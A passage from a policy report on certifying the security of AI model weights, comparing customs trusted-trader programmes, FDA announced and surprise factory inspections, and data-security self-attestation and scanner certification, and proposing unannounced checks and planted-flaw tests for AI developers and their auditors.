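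Countries even differed on what counted as a clean record for a firm. EU rules exclude firms that have committed serious or repeated infringements but do not define those terms precisely. Bulgaria counted an offence as serious if the fine exceeded a set amount, while the Netherlands looked for offences punishable by at least four years in prison. Denmark, Ireland and Spain decided case by case. If one country asked another about an applicant and got no reply, the law treated the applicant as meeting the conditions. Of 1,071 such requests, 94 went unanswered.

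Checks after admission were even weaker. New EU rules required countries to reassess all 14,707 existing authorisations by May 2019, but one of the five countries fully reassessed only 40% of its own. The firms it had not fully reassessed kept their status, even though nobody had confirmed that they met every new criterion. A 2019 action plan by the Commission and member states listed among its concerns that authorised firms were receiving too few checks or none.

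The auditors also looked at import declarations from authorised firms, which qualify mainly by following the rules. In two countries, electronic clearance systems wrongly accepted seven of 60 declarations that claimed a customs exemption for goods worth less than €150. Three countries accepted 90 declarations that broke other EU rules, for instance by presenting commercial shipments of alcohol or tobacco as private ones. Customs still collected the right duty in all these cases. The auditors deliberately picked risky declarations, so the error rate for all authorised firms is probably lower.

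European firms did not always get the lighter checks they had been promised. Only 60% of those that answered the auditors' survey had noticed fewer checks because of their authorised status. One country halved checks for authorised firms, while another did not always take the status into account. A firm that sees no benefit from its status has less reason to maintain its security.

### The case for the programme

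CBP defended CTPAT in 2005 by saying that critics had misunderstood its purpose. It called the programme a voluntary partnership, not a way to confirm that importers complied with regulations. Members that took security seriously would get a lower risk score, so officers could spend their time on everyone else. CBP also described CTPAT as only one of several layers of protection, alongside the targeting system and inspections at foreign ports.

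This is a good argument, and it works even if membership didn't improve any firm. Suppose one in every thousand shipments from members contains contraband, compared with four in every thousand from other firms. Moving a thousand examinations from members to non-members would catch about three more illegal shipments at no extra cost. CTPAT's budget has been $40.5 million a year since 2020, or about $3,700 per member, which is not much for a way of sorting half the country's imports.

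The argument depends on members' cargo being cleaner, and CBP needs unbiased inspections to know whether it is. It also assumes that smugglers don't react. A smuggler who learns that officers seldom open a certain importer's containers has a good reason to use those containers. GAO replied to CBP in 2005 that a layered approach works only if each layer is effective, and that unreliable validation weakens the other layers.

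Some of CTPAT's benefits may not appear in incident counts. Member importers were requiring their suppliers to join, which can spread better security to firms that US inspectors would otherwise never visit. Buxbaum reported that CBP's commissioner, Robert Bonner, was concentrating validations on importers and carriers because they could best put pressure on foreign companies. Firms also seem to value the programmes. Industry officials generally spoke well of CTPAT to GAO in 2017, and the European Commission cited a forthcoming study in which a large majority of authorised firms thought the benefits outweighed the costs. Firms are good judges of whether membership benefits them, but their approval doesn't show that it makes cargo safer.

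Defenders can also object that the programme is meant to stop terrorist weapons, so it shouldn't be judged by counting counterfeits and drugs. A firm might guard well against a bomb and still miss a box of fake handbags. But attacks using cargo are too rare to judge the programme by, so auditors have to use more common violations as a proxy. Thefts of model weights are also too rare to judge a certification programme by, and there is no similarly common violation to count instead.

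GAO found in 2026 that CBP had never estimated how much staff time it would need to deal with members' security incidents. Officials said this was partly because they did not expect members to be involved in any.

### Which relief to offer an AI developer

A government that wanted AI developers to seek certification voluntarily would have to offer them something in return, perhaps benefits modeled on those in the customs schemes. Officials could test a certified developer's security less often, ask it for fewer incident reports, or review its new models faster. They could also accept certificates from abroad, which would appeal to companies that already answer to both California and the EU.

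Less frequent testing is the closest equivalent to CTPAT's main benefit, and it would hide the most problems. Suppose two developers have the same serious flaw in the systems that guard their weights, and each outside test has a 30% chance of finding it. Testers who attack the uncertified developer four times a year have a 76% chance of finding the flaw, while those who attack the certified developer once have only a 30% chance. After a year, the certified developer will probably have the better record, even though its flaw is more likely to remain for a thief to exploit.

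Relaxing the duty to report incidents would be nearly as bad. With so few AI developers, a single missing report could change an overseer's view of a company. The overseer would also need to count the same kinds of incident at certified and uncertified developers, and to recount earlier years whenever it widened the definition. Otherwise a developer's record could appear to worsen fourfold only because the counting rules changed.

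Accepting foreign certificates saves developers from repeating the same audit, but one inspector's mistake then affects every country that relies on the result. The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission negotiated such agreements carefully but did not follow them up systematically. An AI agreement could let countries share the routine paperwork while each still tests security itself by trying to steal the weights.

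Faster review is the safest benefit to offer certified developers. A fast lane at the border need not change the chance that an officer inspects a truck, and a government could likewise review certified developers first while giving them the same review as everyone else. It could also treat the certificate as CBP treats a trader's tier, as one input into a risk assessment that an official can override.

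Developers should not get any of this relief until an outside team has tested them. CBP had some excuse for granting benefits early, because it had thousands of applicants and about 40 specialists. An AI overseer would have few applicants, and its mistakes could do more harm because a theft of weights can't be undone.

Faster processing is worth offering only where there is a queue. AI developers would face one only if a government made them wait for a review before releasing a model. A government unwilling to do that may be tempted to offer fewer tests instead.

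## Factory inspections of drug makers, with and without notice

How much a test reveals also depends on whether the company knows it is coming. The best evidence comes from inspections of drug factories. The FDA has long inspected American factories without warning while giving foreign ones weeks to prepare, but since 2022 it has also inspected some plants in India and China unannounced. Researchers have compared what the FDA found at the same Indian plants with and without notice.

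### How an FDA inspection runs

FDA may inspect a plant before approving a new drug, to check that the plant can make it as the application describes. It may also inspect "for cause", for example after complaints from patients. Surveillance inspections are routine checks on plants whose drugs are already on sale. FDA picks these plants by risk, using each plant's record, the drugs it makes and the time since the last inspection. It cannot inspect them all every year. GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) reports about 4,200 plants subject to inspection in fiscal 2019 and about 1,700 inspections.

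Investigators usually arrive during working hours and ask for the most responsible person on site. They show their credentials, examine the production floor, read procedures and records, and meet managers each day to discuss their findings, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official*. A surveillance inspection covers systems that affect everything the plant makes, such as laboratory controls and the handling of raw materials, so one bad finding can cast doubt on many drugs.

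At the end of the inspection, the investigators use Form 483 to list any conditions that may break the law. The company can reply in writing with a plan to correct them. FDA then gives the inspection one of three outcomes. The shares below come from counts for fiscal 2018 to 2020 in GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022).

| Outcome | Meaning | Foreign inspections | US inspections |
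|---|---|---|---|
| No Action Indicated (NAI) | No deficiencies, or insignificant ones | At most 34% | At most 36% |
| Voluntary Action Indicated (VAI) | Deficiencies that FDA leaves the company to correct | 55% | 53% |
| Official Action Indicated (OAI) | Deficiencies serious enough for FDA to act, for example with a warning letter or a block on imports | 11% | 11% |

FDA reviewers can change the outcome that inspectors recommend. Inspectors recommended an OAI after 336 routine or for-cause inspections abroad in those three years, and reviewers downgraded 137 of those recommendations, or 41%. A reviewer may do this because the evidence is too weak, or because the company has made or promised adequate repairs. A company that responds well can therefore avoid an OAI even if its plant was in bad shape when it was inspected.

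In slides for a webinar on inspections, FDA (2023) said it typically finds more than 90% of drug makers compliant, but GAO's counts show deficiencies in about two-thirds of inspections. The figures are compatible if FDA counts plants rated "voluntary action indicated" (VAI) as compliant, but then "compliant" covers both a plant with nothing wrong and one with many faults to fix. Failing an inspection also doesn't always keep a plant's drugs out of the country. Hwang (2025) reported in *Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet* that FDA granted exemptions to at least 22 foreign factories that had broken its standards.

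### The same Indian plants, without notice

The FDA has given foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice of inspections, according to *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, listed practical reasons for giving notice: visas, travel, translators, the safety of investigators and the high cost of each trip. Notice also makes it more likely that the right staff and records will be there.

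The FDA tried surprise inspections abroad in 2014 and stopped the following year. It began its current pilot in March 2022, at plants in India and China that make medicines for people. An inspection counts as unannounced if the plant gets 72 hours' notice or less, and some plants get less than an hour. The pilot also includes announced inspections, with at least eight weeks' notice.

*Preannounced Regulatory Inspections*, a working paper that Wright, Gray, Ball and Noh released in May 2025, compared FDA's unannounced inspections of Indian plants in the pilot with earlier, announced inspections of the same plants. George Ball, who studies operations management at Indiana University, described the paper to a Senate committee that September. The odds of an OAI were nearly 250% higher without notice, according to Ball (2025), in *Prescription for Trouble*.

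A 250% increase in the odds of an OAI is a smaller increase in its probability. A plant with a 10% chance of an OAI has odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Raising the odds by 250% multiplies them by 3.5, which gives about 0.39, or a probability of 28%. A plant that started at 20% would go to 47%. Ball did not give the starting rate for these plants, but 10% is plausible because the average for foreign plants was about 11%. GAO found that India's rate was higher than the U.S. rate.

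Comparing each plant with itself is a good design because it removes the effect of lasting differences between plants, such as their size or the drugs they make. The sample is probably small, though. Ball did not tell the committee how many plants the comparison covered, but GAO reported that FDA had begun 114 pilot inspections in India by May 2024, 94 of them unannounced. If 94 plants went from a 10% rate to a 28% rate, the number of OAIs would rise from about 9 to about 26. If the two sets of inspections are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from roughly 1.6 to 8. Notice would make a difference even at the low end, but the 250% figure is imprecise.

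Other things also changed between the two inspections. FDA sends two investigators to each unannounced pilot inspection, for safety, whereas most earlier inspections had one, and two people can look at more. The pandemic also came between the two inspections. FDA inspections of Indian plants fell from 305 in fiscal 2019 to 9 in fiscal 2021, and some plants may have let their standards slip while inspections were rare.

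The choice of plants could bias the result in either direction. If FDA picked plants that had recently drawn complaints, it would have found more problems there even with notice. If it picked plants because they had done badly last time, their earlier results would look worse than usual and the comparison would understate the effect of surprise. The pilot could resolve much of this uncertainty, because FDA plans about 250 inspections of each kind. If FDA assigned plants to the two groups at random and sent teams of the same size to both, the difference between the groups would show the effect of notice alone. But by May 2024, FDA had begun only 20 announced pilot inspections in India.

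I would still bet that the effect is real, because it would explain something odd in the older figures.

By GAO's counts, the OAI rate was about 11% both abroad and in the United States, although foreign plants had weeks to prepare and American plants had almost no notice. If notice lowered the rate as much everywhere as it did in India, the foreign rate would have been nearly 30% without it. Like CTPAT members, foreign plants got the gentler check and looked more compliant than they were.

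### What a plant can do with twelve weeks

A plant that knows when an inspection is coming can repair its equipment and retrain its staff, or it can hide its problems. GAO described a Chinese plant making finished drugs that hid its problems. Staff gave an FDA investigator batch records, which document how each lot was made, along with reports on cleaning methods and annual product reviews. When the investigator questioned the validity of some of the documents, the plant turned out to have falsified several of them for the inspection. It also could not provide basic records that GMP requires.

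The investigator caught the fraud by asking questions. An auditor working from a checklist might have passed the plant. Questioning can work with or without notice, but a plant with only an hour's warning has little time to fabricate a year of paperwork.

The Indian result does not show whether plants fix faults before an announced visit or only hide them. If they fix them, the inspection has improved their conduct for at least a few weeks, though the outcome is weak evidence of their conduct during the rest of the year. If they only hide them, patients gain nothing and the outcome is misleading.

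### The same drug from different factories

An inspection outcome is FDA's judgement of a factory, so it does not show whether patients were worse off. Noh, Gray, Ball, Wright and Park tried to find out in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025). FDA treats the place of manufacture as confidential, so they used a database of drug labels to work out which plant made each drug. They then matched American-made generics with generics from emerging economies that had the same active ingredient, form (such as a tablet) and route into the body.

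The matching covered 2,443 drugs, according to Indiana University. India made 93% of those from emerging economies and fully accounted for the result. The researchers counted reports of hospitalisation, disability and death in the FDA's database of adverse events. After they adjusted for sales volume and other factors, Indian-made drugs had 54% more of these reports than their American-made equivalents.

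The difference came mainly from drugs that had been on the market for a long time. Prices fall as a generic ages, so its maker has more reason to cut costs. This suggests that thin profits are more to blame than Indian manufacturing itself. John Gray, one of the researchers, stressed that India has good manufacturers and the United States has bad ones.

Adverse-event reports are weak evidence in any single case. Someone who goes to hospital after taking a heart drug may have gone because of the heart disease, and many real side effects never reach the database. Ball acknowledged the data were imperfect but argued that random errors would tend to hide a difference between countries rather than create one. He is right about random errors, but errors that depend on where a drug comes from could create a difference.

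In another study, an experiment with thousands of consumers and pharmacists, Ball and his colleagues found a strong preference for American-made drugs over Indian ones. A pharmacist who distrusts a manufacturer may be quicker to report it when a patient falls ill. But most patients don't know where their pills come from, so this bias may not explain much of the gap.

The study also does not isolate the effect of inspections, because Indian and American plants differ in more than the notice they get. It is still relevant to how much a buyer can rely on approval, because FDA had to approve every one of these plants before it could make its drug. If even half of the 54% is due to manufacturing, two factories with the same approval can differ enough to put more patients in hospital, and the buyer cannot tell which factory is worse.

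Ball proposes printing the country of manufacture and a quality rating out of five stars on drug labels. In his experiment, people preferred a five-star Indian or Chinese drug to a three-star American one, so they cared more about quality than origin when they could see the rating. A certificate that a firm either has or lacks doesn't let buyers compare quality in this way.

### Evidence that inspections improve factories

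FDA paused most inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Emily Cuddy of Duke University and her colleagues examined inspections from 2012 to 2022 and concluded that the pause may have harmed drug quality (Eglovitch, 2023, *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*). This is evidence that inspections help, since a pause should not reduce quality if visits make no difference.

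GAO's figures are harder to interpret. The share of inspections that ended in an OAI rose from 13% in fiscal 2019 to 30% in fiscal 2021, but the number of OAIs did not rise. Worse compliance could have raised the share, but so could FDA's choice of plants, since it was then visiting mainly those it had most reason to suspect. By fiscal 2023, when routine inspections had resumed, the share was close to its old level. Any damage from the pause was therefore either modest or hard for investigators to detect.

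More than half of inspections also end in a VAI, which means that investigators found faults the company might otherwise have missed or ignored. The company has some reason to fix them before the next visit, but FDA's outcome figures do not show how many it fixes. The prospect of a visit may do more good than the visit itself, but inspection counts do not measure that effect.

FDA's results in China are less favourable. GAO found that, from fiscal 2018 to 2020, inspectors identified serious deficiencies more often at Chinese and Indian plants than at American ones. Those figures may understate the problem, since most plants in China and India knew the inspectors were coming. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA’s drug quality report notes ‘significant’ uptick in inspections since pandemic* that FDA has since sent substantially more warning letters after inspections across all countries. But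 it has also been inspecting more plants, so the letters alone do not show that factories got worse.

### Why China dropped its GMP certificate

American drug makers have to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP) but do not need a GMP certificate. China used to require one, which lasted five years. Its revised Drug Administration Law ended GMP certification on 1 December 2019, but manufacturers still need a production licence and must follow GMP, and inspectors can check them at any time. Officials presented the change as a move from periodic certification to continuous supervision, and as part of a wider effort to reduce the approvals that businesses need.

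A scandal the year before had shown that a certified company could still break manufacturing rules. Changchun Changsheng, a large vaccine maker, held a GMP certificate for its rabies vaccine. In July 2018, after a tip-off, regulators inspected the company without notice and found that it had fabricated production records. Government investigators later found violations dating back to 2014, including the use of expired material in some batches and false dates and batch numbers. The authorities withdrew the certificate and later the company's production licence, and fined the company 9.1 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion).

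China's drug regulator had already proposed abolishing certificates in 2017, so this case was not the only reason China did so. But Changsheng kept its certificate through about four years of violations, and it took an informant and a surprise visit to expose them. Abolishing certificates removed a signal that could mislead buyers but did not give them a better one. A hospital choosing between two Chinese vaccines still has to rely on the regulator to catch such violations.

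### More surprise inspections since May 2025

On 6 May 2025, FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants that make food, essential medicines and other medical products. Martin Makary, its commissioner at the time, called the old practice of warning foreign plants in advance a "double standard". FDA said that even with the warning, it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home. That comparison appears to cover everything the agency regulates, and GAO had found almost no difference for drugs alone.

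Miller and Zeta reported in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* how the mix of inspections had changed partway through fiscal 2026. The numbers of unannounced inspections below are calculated from their percentages.

| FDA office | Inspections, fiscal 2025 | Unannounced | Inspections, part of fiscal 2026 | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 139 | 47% (about 65) | 76 | 87% (about 66) |
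| China | 192 | 19% (about 36) | 114 | 61% (about 70) |

FDA made more unannounced drug inspections in China and India in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. The agency's China office had nearly doubled its unannounced inspections before the year ended. In India, the number had barely changed by then, but the unannounced share had risen because announced inspections fell from about 74 to about 10.

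These figures don't show what the investigators found. The pilot's evaluation should eventually show this, but the pilot was about 61% complete in October 2025 and 62% in March 2026. FDA has made surprise inspections its normal practice in India before finishing the trial meant to test them, which is a reasonable bet given the results Ball described.

Some of the practical problems were minor. In the first phase in India, investigators found one plant out of business and another not ready for them, and went to a different plant the next day. Staffing is a bigger constraint, because each surprise inspection takes two people. In June 2024, four of the seven investigator posts in the FDA's India office and seven of the nine in its China office were vacant.

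The FDA also has no legal power to demand entry to a plant abroad (Bioprocess Online, 2025). It relies instead on the threat of blocking the plant's products at the US border.

### What surprise would mean at an AI developer

An AI developer could hide many of its security problems in an afternoon, whereas a factory may need weeks to hide a contaminated production line. An administrator could cut the number of people with access to the weights from 200 to 30, delete a forgotten copy and switch on monitoring that had been off for a month, then reverse the changes after the inspectors left. Even FDA's 72-hour limit would be far too long, and inspectors would need to see access lists and logs within minutes of asking.

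Inspectors who worked at the company all year could not arrive unannounced, but they could choose what to check without notice. They might pick a computing cluster at random and ask for the names of everyone who had opened the weights in the past 90 days. They might also plant a test case at three in the morning and see whether it sets off an alarm within 30 minutes, as OpenAI wants.

Frequent small checks would be the best way to catch lapses that come and go. Suppose a developer's monitoring is off one day in ten. An audit announced in advance will almost never find it off, because the company will make sure it is running. One check on a random day has a 10% chance of finding the lapse, 12 have a 72% chance of finding it at least once, and 24 have a 92% chance. Finding a permanent design flaw takes a skilled team with plenty of time, and surprise matters less.

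An overseer could also choose at random which checks to announce. A developer that passed 95% of the announced checks and 60% of the rest would be fixing problems before inspectors arrived. FDA's pilot was designed to make this comparison across hundreds of factories, but an overseer could make it at a single developer because each check would take few resources.

Unannounced inspections are less useful if the records are false. To stop a developer from rewriting its logs before an inspection, the overseer could require it to send a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs to an outside body. If someone later edited the logs, they would no longer match the fingerprint, which does not reveal their contents. The developer could still record something false that day, so inspectors would have to compare the logs with other evidence, such as door records and network traffic.

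Unannounced inspections of AI developers would also create a risk that matters much less at a drug factory. If staff had to admit inspectors who arrived without warning, a thief could get in more easily by posing as one. Staff would need a quick way to confirm an inspector's identity through a channel set up in advance. Real inspectors could take bribes even if their visits were unannounced, so they should be able to examine the systems without being able to copy the weights.

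Like FDA in India, a voluntary scheme would have no right of entry. Developers would therefore have to grant access by contract, including at data centres that other companies run for them, and the scheme would have to treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

The overseer should also record what inspectors found before it hears how the developer plans to respond. FDA has some reason to change an inspection outcome to a less serious one when a drug maker promises repairs, because the repairs can make later batches safe. But repairs at an AI developer do nothing about weights that someone has already copied.

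## Self-declaration and checklists in data-security certification

Inspectors cost money, so many data-security schemes begin by asking firms to describe their own security. In a self-attestation, a firm signs a statement that it complies, and nobody outside the firm checks it. Other schemes add an inexpensive check, such as a document review or a remote scan. Data-security schemes resemble a certificate for model weights more closely than customs or medical schemes do, because they aim to stop outsiders from getting at computer files.

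### What auditors found behind the declarations

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires American hospitals, doctors and health insurers to protect patients' electronic records, but it doesn't require them to get a certificate. Each organisation has to analyse the risks to its records and reduce those risks to a reasonable level. Officials usually learn how well it did this only if they investigate.

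In 2016 and 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) audited 166 randomly chosen health-care organisations and 41 of their contractors, also chosen at random. It examined the security of 63 of the organisations and all the contractors. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), only 14% of those organisations and 17% of the contractors had an adequate risk analysis, and 94% of the organisations and 88% of the contractors had not adequately reduced their risks. With a sample of 63, the true share of organisations with an adequate risk analysis could be from about 8% to 25%, which is low even at the top end.

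Some of the organisations sent evidence that had nothing to do with security, such as a description of a patient's prescription coverage. Others sent template policy manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted or used them. Some assumed that buying a security product satisfied the whole rule. Many relied on outside companies to analyse their risks, and these analyses often fell short too.

The auditors only read documents, so a clinic with good security and poor records would have failed. Of the 56 organisations and contractors that responded to the draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood the law or the request. But poor record-keeping probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because the office found the same weaknesses in 2012, when its auditors visited in person.

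The Defense Department also took its contractors' word that they followed NIST SP 800-171, a federal list of security requirements that applies to contractors holding sensitive but unclassified military information. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) assessed nine contractors from a sample of those with defence contracts worth $1 million or more, and found deficiencies at all nine. It also covered a tenth contractor from an earlier audit. Of the ten, seven did not enforce multifactor login and six were slow to fix known flaws.

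A system administrator at one contractor believed that multifactor login wasn't standard for small businesses, although the contract required it. Another contractor thought the locks on its building were a good enough substitute. Neither firm seems to have meant to deceive anyone, but the department could not have learned of these decisions from a signed promise.

The auditors did not choose the contractors at random, so their results can't be used to estimate the failure rate among all contractors. Still, if half of all contractors had been fully compliant, a random sample of nine would contain only deficient ones once in 512 draws. The auditors also found that the department's contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance before or after awarding a contract, and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

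### The Pentagon's retreat from outside assessment

The Defense Department had planned to replace self-attestation with outside checks. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), established in 2019, sorts contractors into levels with different security requirements. In the first phase, contractors could assess themselves. The second phase would have required outside assessments for many of them from 10 November 2026.

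The Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC in July 2026. According to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), government research suggested that the phase would drive many businesses out of defence work. Small firms in particular had complained about the cost. There were also too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that the programme had around 100, while experts thought it needed thousands.

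Contractors must still protect the information, and the first phase remains in force (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). During the pause, the department is relying on self-assessments and some of its own evaluations (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wants a more dynamic programme that depends less on assessments at a single point in time. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix CMMC's problems (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

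More than half of those who responded to the department's request for comments supported the pause, but many of them would have had to pay for the assessments. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, argued against loosening the standard (Arrington, 2026, *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*). Two industry surveys from August support her concern. Contractors had become more confident that they complied, but their ability to prove it had not kept up (Kovacs, 2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*). However, the surveys came from Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which sell products and services to firms that need to comply.

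Seven years after the Inspector General's audit, most contractors therefore still assess their own security. The reasons for the pause apply much less to frontier AI, because its developers can afford outside assessment and a few good teams could assess them all.

### A web shop with 35 planted flaws

Outside assessment helps only if the assessor finds the flaws and insists on repairs. Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested whether assessors do this in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) by building a flawed web shop and paying companies to certify it.

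Businesses that handle card payments must follow a data-security standard written by a council that the card companies set up. Most shops show that they comply by filling in a questionnaire and passing a remote scan every quarter. Only businesses with more than a million transactions a year may also need an on-site audit.

The researchers planted 35 flaws in their shop, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They hired six scanning services, four of them on the council's approved list. After each service's first scan, the researchers fixed only what the service required, then ordered another scan. All six services eventually certified the shop.

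| Scanning service | Approved by the council | Flaws found in first scan, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (same scanning system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

Some of the remaining flaws were serious. No service detected that the shop sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection. None found either of the two places where an attacker could send commands to the database through a login form. The services missed these flaws despite each sending the shop more than 20,000 requests.

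The services also let through flaws they had found. All six saw that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two required the researchers to close it. The council's guidelines call for an automatic failure in such cases, but five of the six services broke them. A lenient scanner may attract more customers, and this problem is worse when the firm under audit picks and pays the auditor.

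Six services are a small sample, and two of them shared a scanning system. But the four approved services had already passed a test on the council's own flawed website. A council member told the researchers that keeping scanners from gaming that test was a priority.

The researchers then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. Because banks require a scan, the researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed one, but they could not confirm this. Some of the flaws counted were less urgent. The most common, on 63% of sites, was failing to check whether scripts loaded from elsewhere had been altered, which an attacker can exploit only with some effort. More seriously, 14% of sites did not force visitors onto an encrypted connection.

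These tests date from 2019, and the scanners may have improved since. The experiment also did not cover on-site audits, which should catch more. Even so, an audited company can be breached. The American retailer Target was listed as compliant when thieves stole the details of 40 million cards in 2013.

### How a checklist displaces judgement

A checklist saves an auditor from deciding what matters at each firm, but it encourages everyone involved to focus on what is easiest to check. The HIPAA audits show that this can happen even under a rule that requires judgement.

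The health-care organisations did best on tasks that were simple to check. About 73% did well at posting their privacy notice on their website, and about 71% at telling patients about a breach on time. Only 6% did well at managing their security risks, which required them to understand their own systems and decide what to fix first. A clinic can adopt a template manual with the right headings without anyone considering its particular risks or deciding which to fix first.

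Organisations can fail at simple tasks even when they have a list to follow. The law specifies what a letter about a breach must contain, and 67% of organisations left out something required. So some of the failures on risk management may be due to general carelessness rather than the difficulty of the task.

Payment-card certification has a different problem: much of the checklist is hard to check. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions (about 9%) on the longest questionnaire for shops. Most of the others concerned company policies or what the software could do. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for answering falsely, although a card company might fine the shop after a breach.

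A shop's certificate can therefore appear to cover 340 questions when an outsider has checked only a small fraction of the answers. The six flaws that no scan could detect included failing to encrypt stored card numbers and administrators' passwords, the kind of data a thief would want. Weight security is difficult to check for the same reason. A remote scan might find an unpatched server, but it can't show how many employees can copy the weights or whether anyone reads the access logs.

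### The case for a minimum standard

Defenders of checklists can reply that the weakest firms need basic protections more than subtle judgement. A short list of cheap, compulsory controls can stop the easiest attacks, even if it does little for firms that are already careful.

The payment-card experiment partly supports this reply. Even the most lenient scanner required the researchers to set a database password, hide the shop's file directories and switch off a risky debugging feature. The strictest required them to fix most of the detectable flaws.

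The researchers' results for real websites fit the same pattern. For seven of the 17 flaws they looked for, at least five of the six services had required a fix in the test shop. None of those seven appeared on more than 4% of real sites. Of the other ten, eight appeared on about 5% or more, and two of those on more than 60%. The scans may have reduced the flaws they covered while doing little about the rest.

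Alternatively, modern software may by default prevent many of the flaws that every scanner catches, since these are probably the best known. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare scanned sites with similar unscanned ones.

The HIPAA audits also suggest that checks can prompt improvements. Half of the 56 organisations and contractors that responded on risk analysis agreed with the auditors' recommendations or adopted them. One small health-care provider had gone from an inadequate risk analysis in 2010 to a detailed one in 2015, before the audit. During the defence audit, one contractor introduced multifactor login across its network.

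This argument is weaker for frontier developers. RAND thought most of them might already have the measures at its lower security levels, so a basic checklist would change little there. It could do more for their suppliers and for smaller firms that host copies of the weights. A thief will look for the least protected copy, so improving security at a poorly protected data centre could matter more than adding another control at a developer's headquarters.

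### General certificates and breach rates

Technology companies often hold more general security certificates, which differ in what an outsider checks:

- **ISO 27001** is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor checks that a firm identifies its risks and has a system for dealing with them, within a scope that the firm defines.
- **SOC 2** is an audit by an accounting firm of controls that the company describes. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.
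- **Cyber Essentials** is a British government scheme covering five basic kinds of technical control. Firms fill in a questionnaire that an assessor reviews. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on testing.

Judging these certificates by comparing breaches at firms with and without them runs into the same selection problem as CTPAT. Suppose 2% of certified firms and 4% of uncertified firms suffer a breach in a year. If the certified firms' rate was already 2.5% before they applied, certification can account for at most half a percentage point of the two-point gap.

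Other biases can make a certificate look less effective than it is. A firm with good logs will discover breaches that a careless firm misses. Large firms may be more likely to seek certification because their customers demand it, and they are also more attractive targets. A raw comparison of breach rates could overstate or understate the certificate's effect, and adjusting for firm size would remove only part of the bias.

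A government could get a much better answer by running an experiment. If more small firms wanted free certification than it could pay for, it could choose among them by lottery, then compare the insurance claims of the firms it chose with those of the rest over the next few years. Claims would be a better measure than reported breaches because insured firms have a reason to disclose their losses. The government could use the same design to compare the two levels of Cyber Essentials and find out whether hands-on testing adds anything to a questionnaire.

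Such an experiment would still provide little evidence about frontier developers, because basic controls might stop most of the criminals who attack small firms but barely slow an intelligence service.

### What developers' existing certificates leave out

OpenAI's ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits are better evidence than a self-attestation, because outsiders examined at least some of its controls. But neither requires a company to show that it could stop a particular class of attacker from copying its weights.

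Scope is another problem. A company could have auditors examine the systems that hold customers' data but not the cluster where it trains new models. That certificate might be adequate for a customer worried about the privacy of their conversations, but someone worried about stolen weights would learn almost nothing from it, even if the auditors had done excellent work.

Some health-care organisations made a similar substitution. They gave the HIPAA auditors a genuine risk analysis from a federal programme that promotes electronic records, but it covered only information in certified record-keeping software. The auditors had asked for a broader analysis.

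Developers have also made voluntary security commitments, which are self-attestations about what they will do. Mitch and colleagues gave self-regulation their lowest rating for both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that firms would comply. They rated industry-led certification medium-low on both. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, based on case studies and interviews, so the gap between the two approaches' ratings is a reasonable guess at how much certification would add to a voluntary commitment.

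### How to check a developer's declaration

A weight-security certificate should state where it applies and separate what the auditor tested from what the developer only declared. Readers could then see what share of the answers the auditor had checked.

The auditor could guard against template paperwork by asking what the developer changed because of its latest risk analysis. A company that identified bribery of staff as a serious threat should be able to point to an account it closed or an approval rule it tightened. If nobody can name a change, the developer probably wrote the analysis just to satisfy the auditor.

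Some flaws, such as an unguarded copy of the weights, should also lead to automatic failure. But the scanning services ignored such a rule, so the overseer would need to see the auditor's raw findings as well as the certificate.

The overseer should test the auditors too. Rahaman and colleagues could fool automated scanners with an invented shop, but no auditor would be fooled by an invented frontier developer. A real developer could instead plant flaws around a dummy file the size of a set of weights, and give the overseer a sealed list of them before the audit. The flaws would have to change each time so that auditors couldn't learn the test. If an auditor found only four of ten planted flaws, the overseer would have good reason to think the auditor had missed some real ones too.

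## Auditors paid by the firms they audit, and regulators who depend on them

When an auditor fails to report a planted flaw, the overseer can't tell whether the auditor missed it or kept quiet. An auditor has a motive to keep quiet if the firm it audits chose it and pays it. Government inspectors can have other motives. Their agency may have to promote the scheme as well as police it, or a firm may have offered them a bribe or the prospect of a job. The best evidence is about fees, because researchers in India tested a different way of paying auditors in a randomised experiment.

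### Pollution audits in Gujarat

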